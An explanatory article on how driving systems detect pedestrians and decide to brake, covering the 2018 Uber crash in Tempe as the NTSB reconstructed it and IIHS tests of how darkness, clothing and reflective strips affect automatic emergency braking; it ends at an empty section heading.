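# Limits of machine vision on real roads and the problem of unusual pedestrians

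## How does a driving system detect a pedestrian and decide to brake?

Pedestrian detection means finding people in the data from a vehicle's sensors early enough for the vehicle to avoid hitting them. Several kinds of product depend on it. Most new cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. Some cars also have driver assistance, which steers or brakes but requires a human to supervise. Robotaxis run on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions.

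Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019, which was 17 per cent of all deaths in motor-vehicle crashes, and injured about 76,000 more. These figures come from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule by which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, required automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new light vehicles. The front of a light vehicle struck 65 per cent of the pedestrians who died, and these are roughly the deaths that forward-facing sensors and automatic brakes might prevent.

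### One pedestrian, step by step

Suppose an adult steps off the kerb on a clear day, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. If nothing changes, the car will reach her path in about 3.6 seconds. Walking at 1.2 metres per second, she will be 4.3 metres from the kerb by then. On a street with a two-metre parking lane, that puts her directly in front of the car.

Detection starts with the sensors. A camera records the woman as a patch of coloured pixels, perhaps eighty pixels tall depending on the lens. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses (the round trip from 40 metres takes about 267 billionths of a second) and adds a small cluster of points in three dimensions. Radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, the first safety report of the robotaxi company that began as Google's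 self-driving car project, says that cameras supply colour and context, lidar works by day and night, and radar works in rain, fog and snow. Sensor fusion combines these readings into one estimate of what is around the car. The raw data does not identify the woman as a person, or even as a single object.

Detection means deciding that something is present at a place in the sensor data, and classification means assigning it to a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. One neural network commonly does both at once. It outputs a list in which the woman's entry consists of a box around her, a label and a score. Kapse (2026), in the narrative review *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that the later stages typically get only the box and the label. Any other information in the image, such as the direction of her gaze, is then lost.

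Each list of detections covers a single instant, so the system uses tracking to link detections over time and keep a record of each object's identity and motion. A typical tracker predicts where each known object is now, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and corrects its estimates. An unmatched box starts a provisional track, and a track is dropped after several frames without a match. The system estimates speed and heading largely from the motion history. At ten frames per second, the woman moves 12 centimetres between frames, which may be no more than the error in her measured position, so the tracker needs several frames to tell whether she is walking or standing still.

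The prediction stage uses the track to estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The label has a large effect on this forecast. As Waymo explained, pedestrians move more slowly than cyclists but can change direction more suddenly, so a pedestrian and a cyclist with the same position and speed are likely to move differently. A wrong label can therefore produce a wrong forecast even when the box is in the right place.

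The planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed, compares possible manoeuvres with these forecasts. If staying at 25 mph would bring the car and the woman to the same spot at the same time, the planner should pick a path that slows or stops the car. In the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a control module then turns the chosen path into commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. AEB can use a much simpler process. It can divide the distance to the person by the closing speed to get a time to collision, check whether the person is in or near the car's path, and brake when the time becomes too short.

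### Training a detector and setting its threshold

The network learns to detect pedestrians from labelled images rather than from a written rule about what a pedestrian looks like. Annotators draw a box around every person in a large set of images. During training, the network produces its own boxes and scores for those images, and a formula called a loss function measures how far they are from the annotators' boxes. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, developers test the network on labelled images it did not train on. A detection usually counts as correct if its box overlaps the annotator's box by at least an agreed amount.

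The network therefore recognizes pedestrians by their statistical resemblance to the people in the training images. Kapse describes the dependence on human labels as a bottleneck. A kind of person who seldom appears in the images, or whom the annotators skipped, has little effect on the network's weights.

The score attached to each box is a number between 0 and 1, usually called confidence. The name is a little generous, since a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of such boxes contain a person unless developers have calibrated the scores to make that true. Developers choose a confidence threshold, and the system discards boxes that score below it. They then measure the miss rate, the share of people present whom the detector fails to report:

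miss rate = people missed ÷ people present

In a made-up example, a detector is tested on images that contain 100 pedestrians. With the threshold at 0.6, it finds 88 of them, a miss rate of 12 per cent, and also reports 5 people who are not there. With the threshold at 0.3, it finds 96 and reports 40 who are not there. Lowering the threshold lets more boxes through and removes none, so for a given network it can never increase misses or reduce false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better network or better input.

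Missing a pedestrian is dangerous, but so is braking hard for nothing, so developers can't simply accept the false alarms. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present, and some of those trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Some systems reduce the tradeoff between misses and false alarms by keeping low-scoring boxes provisionally until the tracker confirms them in later frames, but this takes time.

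A miss rate per image also differs from a miss rate per encounter, because misses in successive frames are not independent. Whatever makes someone hard to detect in one frame, such as a dark coat or an odd silhouette, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If a detector missed people in 10 per cent of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person three times in a row in only one encounter in a thousand. The real rate is likely to be higher.

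### How much road the car needs

All of these steps use up road. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the time between the moment the person becomes detectable and the moment the brakes bite, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before braking begins and the second is the distance covered while braking.

At 25 mph, v is 11.2 metres per second. If t is half a second and a is 7 metres per second squared, which is plausible for firm braking on dry asphalt, the car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake and 8.9 metres while braking, or 14.5 metres in all. It would stop about 25 metres short of the woman, who is 40 metres away.

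If a person becomes detectable only 14.5 metres ahead and the system takes a full second to respond instead of half a second, braking begins with 3.3 metres left. The car hits the person at about 20 mph, four-fifths of its original speed. Without the extra half second spent classifying or tracking the person, it would have stopped in time. The margin shrinks further at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

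Legal stopping distances exclude the time taken to detect a pedestrian, so a vehicle can meet the standard and still take too long to detect one. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the US brake standard measures from the moment force is applied to the pedal, and that under the proposed change the measurement for an ADS would start when the system transmits its electronic braking command.

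### Modular and end-to-end designs

The sequence described so far is a modular design, in which separate components each pass a defined output to the next. Engineers can test each component alone and, after a failure, look for the step that went wrong. But because each component relies on the one before it, an early mistake affects every later step. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune a perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. On a simple benchmark, a detector gains as much from finding a person on a distant pavement as from finding one in the car's lane, although the second is much more useful to the planner.

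An end-to-end design trains one network, or several networks jointly, to turn sensor data into a driving path or into steering and braking commands. As early as 1989, a system called ALVINN used a network with 29 hidden units to compute a steering direction from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image. Many modern versions learn by imitation, with training that reduces the difference between the network's driving and recorded human driving. Guan and colleagues explain that once such a car drifts away from what the human drivers did, it enters situations that are rare in the recordings, and its errors can compound.

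Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo argues against purely end-to-end systems. It writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the early industry used specialised modules, including one just for pedestrians, and that this approach became unmaintainable at scale. Waymo has since moved to fewer, larger models, but it keeps a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

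The contrast between the two camps is less sharp than the labels suggest. Guan and colleagues note that many systems described as end-to-end retain internal maps, object lists or safety filters. From the other side, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that developers can train as a whole, yet which also outputs explicit objects that the checking layer can use. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls the usual story of learned Tesla against hand-written Waymo greatly exaggerated, and cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data directly to planned paths. (A research model is only weak evidence of what runs in the cars.)

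Modular and end-to-end designs plausibly each have strengths and weaknesses with unusual pedestrians. A modular planner may do badly with an object that has no confident label. An end-to-end network can in principle slow down for a shape without classifying it, if training has produced that response, but when it fails to slow, investigators have less to examine. Waymo's two posts don't directly compare the designs' performance on pedestrians, and Axios observes that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry would also benefit Waymo, which has a head start.

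### Why evidence about one kind of system does not carry over to another

AEB backs up a human driver. NHTSA's rule cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. That figure compares human drivers with and without the function, so it does not measure how often the same sensors and software would hit someone if they drove alone.

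Track tests of AEB are narrower still. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the current US regulation, requires pedestrian braking to work at speeds between 6.2 and 45.3 mph and the car to avoid touching a test mannequin. Testers use a dry track with clean sensors and no fog or rain. They also check for false alarms, in tests that include a steel plate of the sort that covers roadworks. The car fails these tests if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking beyond the driver's own. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 2026, announces a proposal to move the deadline to 2031, after preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

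With supervised driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), any crash record reflects both the driver and the software. An attentive driver hides the software's misses by braking first. The design assumes this protection, which is lost when the driver stops paying attention. Waymo reports that in 2012 it tested a freeway system that needed a driver ready to take over at any moment, and found that people trusted it too much and did not watch the road closely enough. It then focused on vehicles that need no driver.

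An automated driving system has no driver to catch its errors, so its crash record is the closest measure of the system itself. But the record applies only to the places, speeds and weather in which the company operates.

### Four kinds of difficulty

The woman in daylight was an easy case. Pedestrians can be difficult for a machine in four ways, each affecting a different step in the process of detecting them and deciding to brake.

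A person may be hard to see. Someone in dark clothes on an unlit road reflects little light back to a camera, so the detector gets a faint signal. Or the sensors may record a person clearly, but the person looks unlike the people in the training images, as a wheelchair user or someone in a bulky costume might. The detector then gives a low score or the wrong label.

A driving system can detect and classify a pedestrian correctly but still fail to predict their movement, for instance when they turn back halfway across the road. A pedestrian may also be hidden. When a child stands behind a parked van, no light, laser pulse or ordinary radar echo from the child reaches the car directly. Whether the car can stop in time if the child steps out depends largely on its speed as it passes the van.

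These problems need different remedies. A more sensitive sensor can help detect the pedestrian in a dark coat, but it doesn't help with the one who turns back. Real cases also combine these problems. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing.

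## Why did a test car with lidar and radar fail to brake for a woman crossing mid-block?

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 when a modified Volvo XC90 SUV hit her at 39 mph. An automated system that Uber was still developing had been driving the SUV for 19 minutes, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019), hers was the first death involving a self-driving vehicle.

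The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, spent twenty months investigating the crash and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The software dates from March 2018, and Uber had changed most of the rules that failed by the end of that year, so the crash is poor evidence of how a robotaxi behaves today.

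The SUV had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar with a range of more than 100 metres. The system logged no sensor faults during the trip. The road was dry and had street lighting.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg walked from the median, on the SUV's left, towards the right-hand kerb. Her route crossed two left-turn lanes, which were just beginning to form, and then two through lanes. The SUV was in the right-hand through lane. When its radar first detected her, she was already about three metres into the road. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the SUV's own data.

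| Seconds before impact | SUV speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | System or operator action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static, outside the SUV's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static, outside the SUV's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV | None |
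| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left through lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the SUV's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path | Plans to steer round the object, to its right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Recognises an emergency; one-second delay begins |
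| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Delay ends; alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software classed unknown objects as "other", and "static" meant that it predicted no movement. Before the emergency, the SUV was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

### How a new label erased her motion

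Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions only while the object's label stayed the same. When the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object with one known position and no known speed, and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

The NTSB gives no reason for this rule. A developer might worry that a changed label means the tracker has switched to a different object, which would make the old positions misleading. But the rule did the most harm with objects that are hard to label.

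The label also determined where the software predicted an object would go. The software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane in the direction of traffic. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could project a path across the road from the person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

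Herzberg took about 2.4 seconds to cross the 13.6-foot-wide left through lane, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres per second. The car's software forecast that she would either stay still or travel up the next lane, and neither would have put her in the SUV's way.

Keeping the history would probably not have been enough by itself. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed on "bicycle" and she walked nearly two metres sideways, yet the software went on predicting that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have relied more on the goal attached to the label than on her measured motion. This is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that prediction drew on more factors than the timeline lists.

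At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed Herzberg's label back to "other", treated her as stationary, and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so by 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked. The software then detected an emergency because she was already in the SUV's lane. It still did not predict that she would cross, because it now classified her as a bicycle and expected a bicycle in that lane to travel along it.

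The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, states that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Beene and Levin (2019) reported this under the headline *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn’t Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers*, which slightly overstates the problem, because the software could detect and label people away from crosswalks. But it could not assume from the start that such a person might be crossing. To predict a crossing, it needed a steady label and an unbroken motion history, and it had neither for Herzberg.

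The NTSB also attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk clearly affected her predicted path, but neither document explains how it would have affected her classification. The software had no class for a person pushing a bicycle, which may have mattered as much.

### The one-second delay

When the software detected the emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began.

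Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that the unfinished system would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. Uber handled the usual tradeoff between misses and false alarms by delaying braking instead of adjusting the detector's threshold.

After the delay, if the car could still avoid the collision within the same limits, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

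These rules rarely allowed emergency braking. If avoiding a stationary hazard already requires braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, it requires even harder braking after the car has driven towards the hazard for another second. A false alarm would clear and the car would carry on, but if a real hazard stayed in the road, the car would usually respond with only the alert and the slowdown. In Tempe the SUV covered about 19 metres during the delay, and the alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

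The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre might be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, because the combination left the operator as almost the only safeguard.

### How much road the SUV had

When the SUV first detected Herzberg, it was about 350 feet (107 metres) away from her and travelling at 44 mph (19.7 metres per second). Tempe police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, its braking distance (v²/2a) would be 21 metres.

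Uber's software limited how hard the SUV could brake and how quickly braking could build up, which lengthened its stopping distance. With those limits, it needed about 41 metres to stop, or about 60 metres with a one-second delay before braking. It still had more than 40 metres to spare when the radar first detected the woman.

The SUV could have stopped within Uber's braking limits if the software had begun braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of roughly 8.4 metres per second squared, which is more than Uber allowed and slightly less than the road surface permitted. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so if the SUV had started braking then, it would probably still have reached her path, though much more slowly.

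UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes a 2018 estimate by a Dr Humphreys that braking for the last 1.3 seconds could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 mph. He used the NTSB's preliminary figures, which differ slightly from the final ones. Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software still would not have braked hard for a crash it could not avoid within Uber's limits. If Uber had also dropped that rule but kept its limit on how quickly braking could build up, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph.

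The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The brake module also had no way to rank commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated how its automatic emergency braking (AEB) would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The AEB braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The SUV avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom ran a track test with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either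 avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

In Volvo's simulation, the automatic emergency braking (AEB) acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The larger difference was that the AEB braked immediately and Uber's system did not. An ordinary car with this AEB and far fewer sensors would probably have done better that night.

### The operator and the company

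The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

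An attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg. Four days later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the SUV could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than in the recording.

The NTSB acknowledged that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her at first, because the SUV was still leaving a curve. The SUV came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres away. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. That estimate seems cautious, since a car braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph stops in the distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds.

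The NTSB focused on the operator because it expected unfinished software to fail, so the safety of a road test depends on the safeguards around it. By March 2018 Uber had removed several of these safeguards. In autumn 2017 it had gone from two operators per vehicle to one, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's before the crash. Uber's test unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Beene and Levin reported Uber's reply that it had had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan.

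The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People monitor automation poorly, as Waymo had found in 2012, and tend to get worse at it as failures become rarer. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised or effectively controlled this risk.

Uber also had good reason to expect people to cross mid-block, although its software did not account for this. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same.

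The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency contributed to the crash. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

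Two factors outside the company also contributed. Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, which violated Arizona law, and a blood test found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and signs on the median prohibited crossing, although the median also had a brick pattern that looked like a path. Arizona's oversight of testing was also insufficient. The state did not require Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would manage the risks. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require such applications and that federal regulators require and evaluate safety reports from every company testing on public roads.

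The software's faults in tracking and prediction matter alongside the probable cause. If the operator had looked up and braked, Herzberg might have lived, but the software would still have had those faults.

### Uber's simulation with revised software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross mid-block. Uber had removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable. It had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's AEB could stay on.

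When the investigators asked whether such changes would have mattered in Tempe, Uber ran a simulation with software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software then predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation.

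How much this shows depends on what data Uber used in the simulation. The NTSB's supporting document describes it as a simulation of the sensor data from the crash. If Uber replayed the recorded data, the result is good evidence that the sensors had captured enough information and that the earlier software had failed to make good use of it. The NTSB's final report instead mentions environmental features and known pedestrian positions. A scene rebuilt from known positions would test prediction and braking, but would be a much weaker test of whether the software could recognise her.

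Uber chose the software, ran the test and reported the result, and it knew which crash the new version had to prevent. Neither NTSB document mentions an independent rerun or says whether Uber had used data from the crash while developing the new version. Software that has been fixed to handle one known failure may not handle others, so a fairer test would use many crossings that the engineers had not seen, with people pushing prams, carts and other objects as well as bicycles. The September version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

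The simulation also does not show how often the new software would have braked for nothing. Uber had added the delay to prevent such false alarms, and it reported no increase in them after removing it. But by then the company was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, whereas the SUV in Tempe had been travelling at 44 mph.

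## How do darkness and clothing affect detection?

Elaine Herzberg was wearing dark clothes at night, but the radar on Uber's SUV still detected her from 107 metres away. Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so they don't depend on street lamps. Ordinary cars seldom have lidar. Their automatic emergency braking (AEB) typically relies on a camera, which depends on available light, sometimes combined with radar.

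### What a camera loses at night

The brightness that a camera records depends on how much light falls on a person and how much of it their clothes reflect. For matt cloth,

L = Eρ/π

where L is the luminance (the light leaving the surface, in candela per square metre), E is the illuminance (the light falling on the surface, in lux) and ρ is the share that the surface reflects. At 20 lux, a white sweatshirt that reflects 80 per cent has a luminance of about 5. A black one that reflects 5 per cent has a luminance of about 0.3, a sixteenth as much.

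The person also has to differ from whatever is behind them:

contrast = (luminance of person − luminance of background) ÷ luminance of background

Contrast is positive when the person is brighter than the background and negative when they form a dark silhouette. When contrast is near zero, the outline disappears, even on a bright street. Engineers can position street lamps to avoid this. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends placing lamps at least three metres before a crosswalk, so that they light the side of the pedestrian facing the car, and providing 20 lux at a height of 1.5 metres (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*).

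On an unlit road, pedestrians are lit only by headlights, whose illuminance falls with the square of the distance. A beam that casts 25 lux on a pedestrian at 20 metres casts only about 6 lux on her at 40 metres. Low beams also point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they may light a distant pedestrian's shins but leave her chest and head dim, whereas high beams light her whole body.

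Dim images are noisy as well as dark. Photons reach each pixel at random, and a quarter of the light gives half the signal-to-noise ratio. The camera can keep its shutter open longer, but this blurs anything that moves. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a woman walking across the road at 1.2 metres per second moves 4 centimetres, or nearly two pixels if she is 80 pixels tall in the image. (Fog and low sun reduce contrast too, by scattering light into the lens.)

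A camera usually detects a pedestrian later when darkness or clothing makes them hard to see, and how much the delay matters depends on the car's speed. If the camera detects someone only 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 25 mph needs 14.5 metres to stop and will stop in time. At 40 mph, the same car needs about 32 metres and will hit them.

### What lidar and radar lose

Lidar works about as well at midnight as at noon, and sometimes slightly better, because sunlight adds noise. Clothing matters more. Matt cloth scatters a laser pulse in all directions, so the light that gets back to the sensor falls with the square of the distance. As long as the person fills the beam, the returned signal is proportional to ρ/R², where R is the distance. The sensor needs a certain minimum signal, so its maximum range grows with the square root of ρ. If a lidar can register a surface that reflects 80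 per cent from 200 metres away, its range for a surface that reflects 10 per cent is

200 × √(10/80) ≈ 71 metres

That distance is ample at city speeds. At 65 mph the same car needs about 75 metres to stop, so a dark coat could leave it too little room. Detecting a person also takes more than registering one pulse. A lidar whose pulses are a tenth of a degree apart would put about 50 points on an adult at 71 metres and only about seven at 200.

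Cloth that looks black can still reflect lidar light well. Automotive lidars mostly use near-infrared light, commonly at wavelengths of 905 or 1,550 nanometres. Many black dyes absorb visible light but let much of the near-infrared through to the fibres, which scatter it back. Carbon-black pigment absorbs both. A lidar can therefore detect two coats that look identical at quite different distances, and a reflectivity of 10 per cent is best treated as a cautious assumption for dark clothes in general.

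Darkness does not affect radar, and clothing has little effect because its waves pass through most dry fabric and reflect from the body. But a person returns a much weaker echo than a car, and many automotive radars measure direction coarsely, so the echo of someone at the kerb can merge with that of a parked car. An AEB system that brakes hard only after its camera confirms a pedestrian still needs light, even if its radar has already detected the person.

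Results from track tests fit this account. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested eight vehicles and found that those with radar identified pedestrians no better than those with cameras alone (Streetsblog USA, *Study*, 2022). Good headlights did not make up for poor street lighting.

### The IIHS clothing experiment

In a paper IIHS released in January 2025, Kidd and Spivey tested whether the things that make pedestrians easier for drivers to notice also help AEB. They drove three 2023 small SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The mannequin crossed from the near side of the road in some runs and from the far side in others. Without braking, each car would have hit it a quarter of the way across the car's front.

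The mannequin wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, a retroreflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with three-centimetre retroreflective strips on the limbs and major joints. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it shines brightly in headlights. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 lux or the recommended 20 lux. The cars used low beams, except in one extra set of runs with high beams, black clothing and no road lighting.

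IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination. A reduction of 100 per cent means the car stopped in time in every run.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
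| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% | 68% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% | Not tested |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% | Not tested |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | Not tested |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88 per cent of 59, and the Subaru in one run out of 53. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for the strips, at any light level, which made the strips worse than plain black in five of the six comparisons. (In the sixth, the Honda on an unlit road, black also scored zero.)

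The best outfit differed between the two weaker cars. White helped the Honda most, but only when the road had some lighting. The Mazda did best when the pedestrian wore the jacket on darker roads and plain black at 20 lux.

The percentages are rough. The researchers ran each condition up to three times and stopped early if a car kept failing or kept stopping, so a typical percentage is based on about four runs. They did not test for statistical significance. Kidd and Spivey write that they found no evidence that extra lighting made performance worse, yet the Honda's average for white clothing fell from 95 to 62 per cent when the lighting doubled. With so few runs, that drop could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the zeros for the strips, because they recur in every condition on two different cars.

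The Subaru's result shows that a production car could handle nearly all of these conditions. Its system uses a pair of forward cameras and no forward radar, while the two cars that did badly had both cameras and radar. The experiment can't show why the Subaru did better, since its cameras, headlights and software all differ from the others'. Kidd and Spivey say the fault in the other two cars could be either insufficient hardware or detection software that is too brittle to cope with changes in appearance.

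Little in IIHS's earlier ratings suggested this. Until 2024 IIHS rated pedestrian AEB separately for day and night. At night it gave the Forester its top grade, "superior", and the CR-V the next grade, "advanced". It had not rated the CX-5. The mannequins in those tests always wore black shirts and blue trousers.

### Why reflective strips could do worse than black

Human drivers can recognise a walking person from a few moving points at the joints, an ability that psychologists call biological motion perception. Reflective strips on the wrists, knees and ankles therefore help drivers recognise pedestrians in the dark. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot use the rhythm of the movement, and one that uses several frames would have to learn the pattern from examples.

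Kidd and Spivey suggest that the two systems may have treated the strips on black cloth as a segmented form instead of a complete human one. They did not test this hypothesis by varying the strips, and they did not have the detectors' internal outputs.

A plain black outfit gives the camera a faint but continuous figure. Reflective strips might segment that figure by adding several very bright bars. If the camera shortens its exposure to suit the bars, the cloth between them becomes even darker. The detector then receives separate bars, which may look more like road furniture than like the people in its training images. The exposure step is also untested, and its effect would depend on how each camera handles very bright and very dark areas in the same frame.

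The segmentation hypothesis fits the Mazda's results fairly well, since the car slowed for the jacket, a single bright shape, and ignored the strips. It fits the Honda's results less well because the Honda ignored the jacket too, although a bright torso above invisible black legs is arguably also an incomplete figure. Overexposure, or a lack of such clothing in the training images, might explain the Honda's results better.

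Kidd and Spivey also warn that testing with mannequins built to a common specification may encourage manufacturers to design their software narrowly around them. If so, the strips did badly partly because they made the mannequin unlike the one in the official tests. But the Subaru coped with the strips despite facing the same official mannequin, so this kind of testing doesn't inevitably lead to narrow software.

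Real road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent orange or yellow, not on black, and Kidd and Spivey left that combination to future research. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested it later in 2025 with an outfit that met the ANSI Class 3 standard, which AAA (2025) describes as a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the outfit's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

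The brighter cloth therefore did not reliably solve the problem, which is some evidence against black gaps being the whole explanation. It does not rule them out, because the strips are still far brighter at night than the cloth around them. Fluorescent dyes glow by converting ultraviolet and blue light, and headlights supply much less of both than the sun does. A direct test would compare the same strips on cloth of several brightnesses and record the detector's scores.

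### Pedestrian AEB on real roads

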